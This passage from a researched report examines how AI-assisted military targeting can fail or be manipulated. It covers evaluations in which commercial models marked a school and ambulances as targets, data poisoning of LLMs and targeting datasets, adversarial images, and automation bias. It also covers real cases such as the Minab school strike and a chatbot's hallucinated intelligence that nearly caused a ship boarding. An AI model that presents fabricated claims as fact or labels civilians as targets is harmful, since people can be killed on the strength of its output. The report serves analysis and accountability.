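With so few trials, chance could have affected the results considerably. If the trials were independent, 22 out of 32 would be consistent with a true rate from about 51% to 82%. A model that marked the school 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never marking it in 32 trials. A larger problem is that every trial concerned the same school, next to a military site, so the results show only how consistently each model treated that school. The models might make far fewer errors with a school surrounded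 by houses.

The scoring could also have counted some imprecise boxes as misidentifications. A loose box around the compound might cover the school even if the model had not mistaken the school for a military building. The distinction helps explain the error, but people in the school could be in danger either way if other software passed the whole box on as a target.

Results can change a lot from one version of a model to the next. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite pictures, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Vals AI connects the change in Claude to the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave. The timing fits, but successive versions also differ in many other ways. An organisation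 that measures a model's error rate would have to measure it again after an update.

### What the developers replied

Anthropic told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that the results were not acceptable. It said it bans users who do this and was already developing more safeguards. A spokesperson objected that the evaluation measured image recognition, not Claude's competence or involvement in any real operation. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models and was working on safeguards for drones and drone software. Google said it does not design or intend its models for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg. A Pentagon official declined to comment on an external report but said the department rigorously verifies intelligence.

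Anthropic's objection is fair but limited. Vals AI did not test a weapon system, and it says it did not set out to measure how accurately the models picked targets, whether their choices were lawful, or how they would perform in American military practice. The researchers had no access to the versions that developers adapt for government use, and they left out human oversight and legal checks. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI also considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at the time because of delays and limited onboard computing.

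Such models could still affect a weapon indirectly. Vals AI warns that people could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train a targeting system on it. If the labelling model marks ambulances as targets, the new system may learn to do the same. The effect would resemble subpopulation poisoning but would be accidental. Checking the labels by hand could prevent this, but it would require the work that the model was meant to save.

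### Protective emblems and written tests

Hospitals, ambulances and medics may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal to show that they are protected. No armed force appears to have published a test of how often its classifiers recognise these emblems.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting algorithms fail to recognise protected emblems. It begins with attacks on civilians, including one in April 2024 on a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza. Markings did not keep people safe in such attacks, but it does not follow that software missed them, since a person may have disregarded them or no algorithm may have been involved. A charity's logo also differs from a red cross, so a classifier trained to recognise one might not recognise the other.

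A direct test would show a classifier the same vehicle with and without an emblem, from different heights and in different light. The difference between the false positive rates with and without it would measure how much protection the emblem gave. The Vals pictures do not provide that comparison. Some models marked the ambulances in them, but a model might have overlooked the emblem, or recognised it and marked the vehicle anyway.

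The result would also depend on the sensor. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a cross one metre wide covers about three pixels in each direction, hardly enough to distinguish it from a square. A thermal camera records heat, so a painted cross may disappear if it is as warm as the roof around it. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that works across several frequencies and examines how software could recognise it under different conditions. It also considers how to distribute such emblems, since people could misuse them. Misuse could increase false positives, because an army that expects fighters to misuse emblems may discount them.

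Other tests of military AI use text instead of images. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models choose targets over several turns of a simulated conflict, and all three chose some civilian ones. The test measured which targets the models chose, so it doesn't show how well a model recognises a civilian in a photograph.

*ARMOR 2025 (2026)* tests models with multiple-choice questions about military doctrine. The paper suggests that procurement officers could use the test to screen commercial models before allowing them onto secure networks, but acknowledges that the questions do not cover real-time sensor uncertainty or deliberate deception. A model could therefore pass and still mislabel a blurred or doctored picture of an ambulance.

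### When most of the flags are wrong

When fighters are rare, most of the people a system flags as fighters can be noncombatants. In a hypothetical example, a system assesses 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It flags 95% of the fighters and 2% of the 9,900 others. It flags 95 people correctly and 198 wrongly, so 68% of the 293 people flagged are not fighters, even though the system's overall accuracy is 98.0%.

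Suppose that manipulation raises the false positive rate from 2% to 60% for a group of 500 civilians, such as people who drive the same kind of van. The system then flags 300 of them instead of 10, while its results for everyone else stay the same.

| | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Civilians flagged | 198 | 488 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 68% | 84% |
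| False positive rate in the affected group | 2% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 95.1% |

The risk to the van's drivers is 30 times higher, although overall accuracy has fallen by less than three percentage points. A test on 100 pictures of these drivers would produce about 60 false positives instead of two, but only a developer who thought to test that group would see them.

A sudden increase in flags, from 293 to 583, could also alert the users. But if someone had corrupted the training data before the army first used the system, the users would have no earlier total for comparison.

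Published error rates need careful reading for the same reason. Journalists reported that Israel's Lavender system was wrong about roughly 10% of the people it marked. In the invented example, the corresponding figure is 68%, although the system flags only 2% of civilians. Someone who compared 10% with 2% would wrongly conclude that the invented system was safer.

### People who follow a machine's advice

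A human reviewer is responsible for rejecting a decision-support system's wrong flags. The reviewer may miss something because the software did not flag it, or may accept wrong advice, for example by approving a false positive.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how people respond to an automated aid's errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to report an event, participants noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people working without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though their training and reliable instruments contradicted it.

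The participants were students, but professionals can be misled too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped, but wrong advice still had a large effect on experts doing familiar work. An analyst looking at a drone picture faces a similar task but may do worse, because a radiologist can more often learn later what the image really showed.

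*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came closer to a targeting decision. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then identified one of the pictures without its mark and decided whether to strike. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

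That task mostly tested memory, and participants may have changed their answers easily because they were unsure from the start. An analyst who can keep studying the picture might be more confident. The experiment weakens the case for one popular remedy, making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because these participants had already committed to an answer and still changed it.

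Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course might therefore make reviewers trust AI more without making them more careful. The study cannot establish this, because it compared different people rather than the same people before and after training.

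Reviewers can also make a good system worse by rejecting correct advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding a person to a classifier therefore does not guarantee fewer errors. If reviewers were free to change "civilian" labels too, they would sometimes reject correct ones.

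### Less time for each decision

If one analyst reviews every flag in the invented example during an eight-hour shift, the analyst has about 98 seconds per flag with 293 flags and about 49 with 583. An attack that creates false positives therefore also leaves the reviewer less time to notice them, unless the army adds staff or delays some reviews.

Several organisations argue that humans already have too little time to verify AI targeting decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the speed and scale of AI targeting systems reduce the opportunities for human verification. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) shares this concern and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues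 that US law should require human involvement in lethal decisions. It adds that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy useful, such as the loss of communications.

The experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear-cut than these arguments about military practice. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and several forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how participants used the assistance and which forms helped them most. The effect also differed between people who generally relied too much on the AI and those who did not. An army cannot assume that every reviewer accepts more bad advice when hurried, or that a test without a deadline predicts what reviewers will do in combat.

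### Altered pictures and the human eye

How much a reviewer can help depends on the kind of manipulation. If a faint adversarial change to an image makes a classifier label a farmer's pickup "armoured vehicle", the reviewer still sees a pickup. Human review should work best against this kind of manipulation, provided that the reviewer looks at the picture and not just at the label.

However, people are not completely immune to these changes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that the changes made participants choose the wrong label more often when they saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a small influence even when the changes were very faint and people could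 look for as long as they wanted. Participants had to say, for example, which of two pictures looked more like a cat. A slight preference in a forced choice is much weaker than a belief that a pickup is a tank, so this effect is probably a minor concern for an analyst with a clear picture and enough time.

Deepfakes are harder for reviewers because reviewers see the same false content as the machine. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants. People correctly classified material as real or fake about 56% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. Much of this research concerned faces and voices, and an analyst who knows an area well might do better with a picture of a local farm. Still, these results provide little reason to rely on visual inspection alone.

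A model trained on poisoned data may mislabel a genuine picture. A reviewer can spot the mistake if the model labels an ambulance as a tank. But if it labels one man in ordinary clothes "fighter" and another "civilian", the picture may not show which label is wrong. The reviewer then has only the model's confidence level and whatever other information the army has about the men. That other information needs to come from a source the attacker has not also corrupted.

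### How much protection approval gives

Human approval can also come too late to catch a wrong label. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes the American Maven Smart System, in which models classify objects and assign confidence scores. Once an object is formally designated as a target, the system recommends ways to strike it, and an officer reviews the recommendations before authorising an attack. An officer who is comparing weapons may give little thought to whether the target was correctly identified. The risk of missing a wrong label therefore depends on how carefully people checked the identification earlier.

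Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that AI companies' promises about fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the decision-support tools they are helping to build. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reasons that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias weakens the human check. This does not necessarily follow, since a reviewer who rejects most wrong flags makes a system safer than one that acts on its own, even if the reviewer is biased. The experiments support her premise about automation bias, but how much safety a biased reviewer still adds has to be measured.

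The invented example shows why that measurement matters. Suppose reviewers reject 80% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones. Without manipulation, they prevent about 158 wrongful approvals but still approve about 40 civilians and 86 fighters, so nearly a third of the people approved are civilians. With manipulation, they approve about 98 civilians if they remain just as accurate.

But whatever misleads the machine may also mislead the reviewers. If the drivers of that van now look suspicious to them too, and they reject only 30% of the wrong flags in the affected group, they approve the flags on 210 people from the group and about 38 other civilians. The total of 248 is more than six times what it would be without manipulation, although there are only about two and a half times as many wrong flags.

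An army could measure how often its reviewers accept false positives by adding pictures of known civilians, falsely labelled as targets, to a training exercise with realistic deadlines and recording the share they approve. Some of the pictures could be altered or fabricated to test whether manipulation makes reviewers approve more of them. No armed force appears to have published such a test.

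## Cases recorded in recent wars

Recent wars have produced fabricated satellite pictures, decoys meant to confuse sensors, and AI-assisted mistakes that endangered or killed civilians. No public account shows that tampering with the data a military system received caused it to label a protected person or object as a target. In some cases there is good evidence of manipulation but no sign that it misled a machine. In others, a machine or the people relying on it made a serious mistake, but nobody has found manipulation.

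### Fake satellite pictures of the Iran war

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X. It claimed they showed American radar equipment "completely destroyed" at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image from 2025 of a base in Bahrain, according to *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. One clue was a row of parked cars in exactly the same positions in the genuine image and the fake. The fake drew millions of views in several languages.

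Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, pointed out a later fake, an AI-generated satellite image that supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had attacked the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real aircraft elsewhere. The coordinates on the image were gibberish, and AFP detected Google's SynthID watermark in it. A fabricated photograph of a rescued American colonel fooled Texas governor Greg Abbott and Congressman Mike Lawler, who both shared it and then deleted it, according to PolitiFact.

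The fakes reached people, but none of these reports contains evidence that one reached a targeting system. The journalists counted views and shares, which do not show what military software collected. Some decision-support systems take in social media posts, so a fake could have entered one without anyone outside the army learning of it.

These fakes would have been unlikely to put a civilian on a target list. Software that treated the Tehran Times picture as genuine would record a radar as destroyed, which could distort a damage assessment or lead a commander to think a second strike was unnecessary. To make software misclassify civilians as military, a forger would have to add something military to a civilian place, and none of the fakes that AFP describes did that.

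After a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures circulated that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that they were fake. An army without recent pictures of the airport would find such a check much harder.

### Decoys and tyres on aircraft

A decoy is a fake object meant to be seen by a real camera. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them, according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drones had filmed the replicas and passed on their locations. The officials had an interest in describing the ruse as a success, and nothing in their account suggests that a classifier, rather than a person watching the video, mistook the replicas for launchers. A replica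 beside a house could draw a missile strike that kills the people inside, whether the replica fooled a person or a machine.

The best-known reports of deception aimed at machines concern Russian bombers. A satellite picture from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid on its wings and fuselage. Business Insider reports that some observers thought the tyres might confuse weapons that find targets by matching images, while others thought they might shield the aircraft.

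An image-matching weapon compares a stored picture of its target with what its camera records. Imagine a gardening robot that finds a white bench in the same way. It divides its stored picture into 100 squares and stops when at least 80 match the camera's view. On most days 92 match. If someone lays dark cushions over 20 of those 92, only 72 match and the robot drives past. Tyres laid on an aircraft's wing could disrupt its pattern in a similar way.

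The following year, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the Russian tyres at a public discussion in Washington. Business Insider quotes her as calling a plane seen from above the "classic unclassified example" and saying that with tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" it. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated her remarks as the US military's confirmation of its headline claim, though the quoted words are more general.

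Moore may have known of secret tests, but she gave no failure rate and described no missile that missed. Her command is responsible for the Middle East, not the war in Ukraine. The pictures show that Russia put tyres on aircraft, and her remarks make it plausible that the aim was to confuse machines. Neither shows that the tyres ever defeated a weapon. If the tyres did, the result was a false negative, since they would have hidden a real bomber. A missile that failed to find its target could still hit something else and harm civilians near an air base, but that is a different danger from a system labelling them as targets.

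### Websites that chatbots cite

An attacker can also publish false text for software to collect and pass on to AI developers. Many researchers suspect that this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency Viginum exposed in February 2024. The sites republish huge amounts of material from Russian state media and Telegram channels but attract few readers. If that suspicion is correct, the network is an attempt at data poisoning, which some researchers call "LLM grooming" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot).

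Reports disagree on how much the Pravda network influences chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They argue that the chatbots cited these sites mainly when there was a data void, meaning that reputable sources had published little on the question.

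The questions probably account for part of the difference. NewsGuard asks about each false claim in three ways: neutrally, in words that assume the claim is true, and as a request to help spread it. The last two push the chatbot towards the false answer. This is a fair test of attempts to misuse a chatbot, but it overstates how often an analyst asking an open question would get a false answer.

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because it found the claim through a web search while answering, and the two cases call for different remedies. Only training changes the model's parameters. If the chatbot found the claim by searching, its developer can block the website. A link to a Pravda article in an answer suggests a search, so it is poor evidence that the Pravda network has poisoned the model itself.

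Chatbots sometimes repeat false claims about wars, however those claims reach them. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots in June and found false information in 94 of 330 answers (28%). The chatbots corrected the false claim in 198 answers and gave no real response in 38. NewsGuard reports a failure rate of 40% because it also counts the non-responses, although these do not mislead anyone. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the Iran-Israel war. An intelligence analyst who asked about Iranian supplies could have received that answer. There is no public evidence that the Pravda network, or any similar campaign, has influenced a military decision in this way.

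### Combat footage as training data

Weapons developers also collect material from the internet. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models. In one case, a small and probably freelance team in Russia had used Claude's coding tool to help write software for a swarm of attack drones. *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a CNA commentary by the doctoral researcher John Heckman, describes how the team trained its targeting software on combat videos scraped from Ukrainian sources and divided into "enemy" and "friendly" groups.

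The software would allow a drone to select targets, including people, and set off its explosive without human approval. The team tested it with a simulated location in the Donetsk region. The public evidence comes from Anthropic, which could observe how the team used Claude. Heckman's commentary does not describe any use of the software in combat.

Nobody has reported that the videos were false or planted for the team to find. The danger to civilians came from the design. The software had only the labels "enemy" and "friendly", so it had no label for a farmer who belonged to neither side. A drone that accepts any "person" as a target can attack a civilian without misclassifying anyone.

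The case confirms that footage anyone can post may become training data for a weapon. Heckman notes that Anthropic did not say where the videos came from, and suggests they may have come from military Telegram channels or archives assembled by journalists and researchers. In principle, an attacker could post misleading videos in such places. But if the developers sort the videos themselves, the attacker cannot choose the labels and would have to use clean-label poisoning, which performed badly in experiments where the attacker did not know the network.

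Ukraine's drone video system has gathered more than two million hours of footage since 2022, and an American company, Enabled Intelligence, says it has packaged more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video for sale as military training data. One planted hour would be 0.0002% of half a million. Experiments on language models suggest that even such a small share could still do harm, but a company that sells footage can at least record where each video came from.

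Another case in Anthropic's report involved hackers whom Anthropic connected to Midnight Blizzard, a group with links to the Russian state. They had taken software from a military drone's vision system, and over several days they used Claude to work out how it was designed. A theft like this could give an enemy the inside knowledge needed for a white-box attack. Heckman does not report that the hackers recovered the vision model's parameters or used what they learned to mislead it.

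### The strike on the Minab school

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian authorities have reported at least 175 deaths. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them with the names and ages on body bags and caskets.

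The main official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which said on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe American forces had carried out the strike. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

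Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation have told journalists what went wrong. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, play markings and a football pitch. At least one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners use for targeting.

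The outdated classification then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes, and the government wanted an overwhelming attack, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

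These details come from anonymous officials, and other accounts differ. The UN mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the officials do not mention as a cause. Both accounts could be true, since a wrong classification might have made a report about a commander more believable. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that planners used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. An image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and playground, so either the planners' image was older or less detailed than the commercial ones, or somebody misread it.

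The records already wrongly labelled the school a military building, and Maven passed that label on with the rest of the data. No public account shows that an image classifier examined the school and labelled it that way. The officials named overreliance on AI as one of several failures, though NDTV presents it as the explanation for the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

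No official or investigator has suggested that Iran or anyone else manipulated the data. Officials say that nobody corrected an old record, which can happen without an attacker. Minab is therefore strong evidence that a false entry can pass through an AI-assisted process and lead to civilian deaths, but it is not evidence that anyone planted the entry.

It also raises the question of whether a classifier could have prevented the strike by examining a recent picture. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. How much they help would depend on the models and the task, since some commercial models marked the school as a military target when Vals AI showed them satellite pictures of Minab.

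### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the Iran war. A person caught the error before it hurt anyone. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded from classified data and public sources that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the answer as an official report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it like any other report.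 Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced its contents, and stopped the operation.

This is the clearest case of a machine's false answer nearly leading to military action. A commercial ship came close to an armed boarding, and in other circumstances the same mistake could presumably have led to an attack. But the case involved text, so it isn't evidence of how often image classifiers make such mistakes.

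No account mentions manipulation. Chatbots sometimes make claims that their sources do not support, which researchers call hallucination, and CNN's sources described the error in these terms. Because the chatbot also consulted public sources, a false article could in principle have caused the error, but there is no evidence that one did. An investigator could check by comparing the chatbot's answer with the documents it retrieved. If none of them mentioned nuclear parts, the model must have made up the claim or misread something.

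The officials who reviewed the false claim in the near miss rejected it only after the analyst and the first commanders had accepted it. They traced the claim to its origin, which they could do because they had time before the boarding. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets.

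### The error rate reported for Lavender

The best-known error rate for AI-assisted targeting is the 10% reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The figure comes from an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six intelligence officers told him anonymously that the system had marked about 37,000 people at its peak. Early in the war, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% had links to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the system's lists.

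The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The 10% figure comes from anonymous insiders describing an internal check, and no outsider has confirmed it.

Even if the officers were right, the 10% figure is less precise than it sounds. If staff had checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The number of people on the list also changed with the threshold the army chose, so a rate from one sample may not have held later. Multiplying 10% by 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, but this is a rough estimate and does not show how many of them the army attacked.

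The check also seems to have used a loose standard, counting the system as right if a person had links to Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza, so someone who worked for its civil administration could count as a correct result and still be a civilian. The share of noncombatants among those marked could therefore have been higher than 10%.

The officers described several kinds of error, none of which involved manipulation. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of militants. It also marked people who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. One source said the developers had trained the system with civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas operatives. If so, the system learned from the developers' own labels to treat a group of civilians as militants, a result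 much like the one an attacker would seek by poisoning the data.

Human review apparently did little to correct this. Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. A reviewer who hears a woman's voice on an intercepted call can catch a mistake, but checking the target's sex cannot distinguish a male civil defence worker from a male fighter.

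### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

Fakes can also harm civilians by making people doubt genuine evidence. A few days after the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic (Rigot and Mahsa Alimardani, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

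In a similar case reported from Gaza, Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Garbled text is a common flaw in generated pictures, but it is also common on cheap textiles. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real.

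The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people gain from doubts about whether pictures are real. An accuser can benefit without making a deepfake, just by saying that a picture looks generated. The victims or their supporters then have to find the original file, the place and the witnesses. Free detection software is little help because detectors also label many genuine pictures as fake.

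Doubt can also endanger people during an attack, because someone who ignores a genuine warning may stay in a building that is about to be attacked. Rigot and Alimardani write that AI-generated emergency alerts and fake official messages circulated alongside real ones in Iran during the Israeli strikes of June 2025. Israel's evacuation notices were sometimes vague or inaccurate, and many Iranians had learned to distrust every side, so people had trouble telling whether a warning was real.

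These cases show that doubt about pictures affects people, but it is unknown whether it has affected a targeting system. An army could lose evidence of civilians in an area if its analysts or software rejected genuine photographs. It could also fail to learn from a mistaken strike if it treated pictures of the victims as propaganda. In Minab, the denial of the graves photograph did not stop the Pentagon from investigating. Officials involved in that investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

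### What secrecy hides

Much of the public evidence on these errors depends on anonymous officials, because armed forces rarely publish their investigations. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike began in March 2026, and officials say it was nearly complete several months before September. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the military delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

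If an enemy did fool a targeting system, both sides would usually have reasons to keep quiet about it. The army would not want to reveal a weakness it had not yet fixed. The enemy would want to keep using the method, which would become much less useful once the army knew about it and retrained its model. The army might also not know it had been fooled, since investigators who find an outdated record or a careless analyst may look no further.

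If disclosure is rare, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that manipulation has caused no wrongful strikes. Suppose that it has caused either none or ten, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. If each of the ten strikes had an independent 5% chance of becoming public as a case of manipulation, the chance that none would become public is 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60%. The absence of confirmed cases should then lower the estimated probability of the ten strikes from 50% to about 37%. If the chance of disclosure were 50% for each strike, the probability would fall to 0.1%. Both disclosure rates are invented, and nobody outside the armed forces is well placed to estimate the real one.

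Secrecy is not evidence that manipulated targeting systems are causing such strikes. The public record would look the same if nobody had ever tried to manipulate a system, or if every attempt had failed. Showing that hidden cases exist would require other evidence, such as a leaked investigation, a recovered training set with planted pictures, or a captured device that carries a trigger.

The known fakes are also a biased sample. Journalists find the ones that spread widely, as fakes made to influence public opinion are meant to. A forger trying to mislead an army's software would gain nothing from millions of views and might need only one post in a channel from which the army collects data. The fakes found in the Iran war are therefore little guide to how often anyone tries to mislead military software.

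An army that has killed civilians has one reason to disclose manipulation, since it could shift some of the blame to the enemy. The officials who described the Minab inquiry instead blamed their own side's outdated records, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on software. This makes manipulation less likely in that case, because people seldom invent an explanation that makes their own institution look worse.

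## Legal analysis of manipulated targeting data

If investigators proved that an enemy had tampered with a targeting system, they would still have to work out whether the law had been broken by the army that fired the weapon or by the enemy that arranged for it to hit the wrong people. The main treaties on the conduct of war do not mention adversarial examples or data poisoning, so lawyers have to apply rules that diplomats wrote with smokescreens, decoys and false flags in mind.

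### The rules on attack and deception

Most of these rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel, Iran and the United States have not ratified it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

| Rule | Articles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Armies must direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects |
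| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | An army must not attack if it expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precautions in attack | 57 | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected |
| Precautions against the effects of attacks | 58 | Each side must, as far as feasible, protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations |
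| Ban on perfidy | 37(1) | Nobody may kill, injure or capture an enemy by falsely inviting him to trust in legal protection |

Under Article 50(1), an army must treat a person as a civilian if it is unsure whether they are one. When a classifier has only the labels "civilian" and "fighter", its scores are the only indication of doubt, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt the army will accept. In the earlier example, 68% of the flags were wrong, and a commander who knew this could hardly claim that a flag was enough to verify a target.

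The law judges a commander by the information reasonably available before the attack. A commander deceived by a convincing fake can therefore kill civilians without breaking the law, provided he made every feasible check. But an incorrect database entry is not a complete excuse. The UN mission on the Minab school strike found recklessness because, in its view, American forces had known of the risk.

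Deceiving an enemy is usually lawful. Article 37(2) permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers were ordinary ruses. Pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come to accept is perfidy, which is unlawful. Article 38 separately bans misuse of the red cross and other protective emblems, even if nobody is hurt.

### Which side is the attacker

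Suppose Northland's drones choose targets with a classifier, and Southland hangs a banner that makes the classifier label a house as a military depot. A drone then destroys the house. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, explains why lawyers could disagree about which side attacked the house.

Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy. Northland fired, so on one reading it is the attacker and the banner is a ruse. If enemy deception causes a bomb to miss, the side that dropped it is still the attacker. Northland also had to allow for tricks it could foresee, and if it released drones with badly poisoned training data, it might be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

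On the other reading, Southland is the attacker. Many lawyers now treat a cyber operation as an attack if it has violent effects, even though computer code is not violent in itself. The same reasoning applies to a banner that foreseeably causes a drone to destroy a house.

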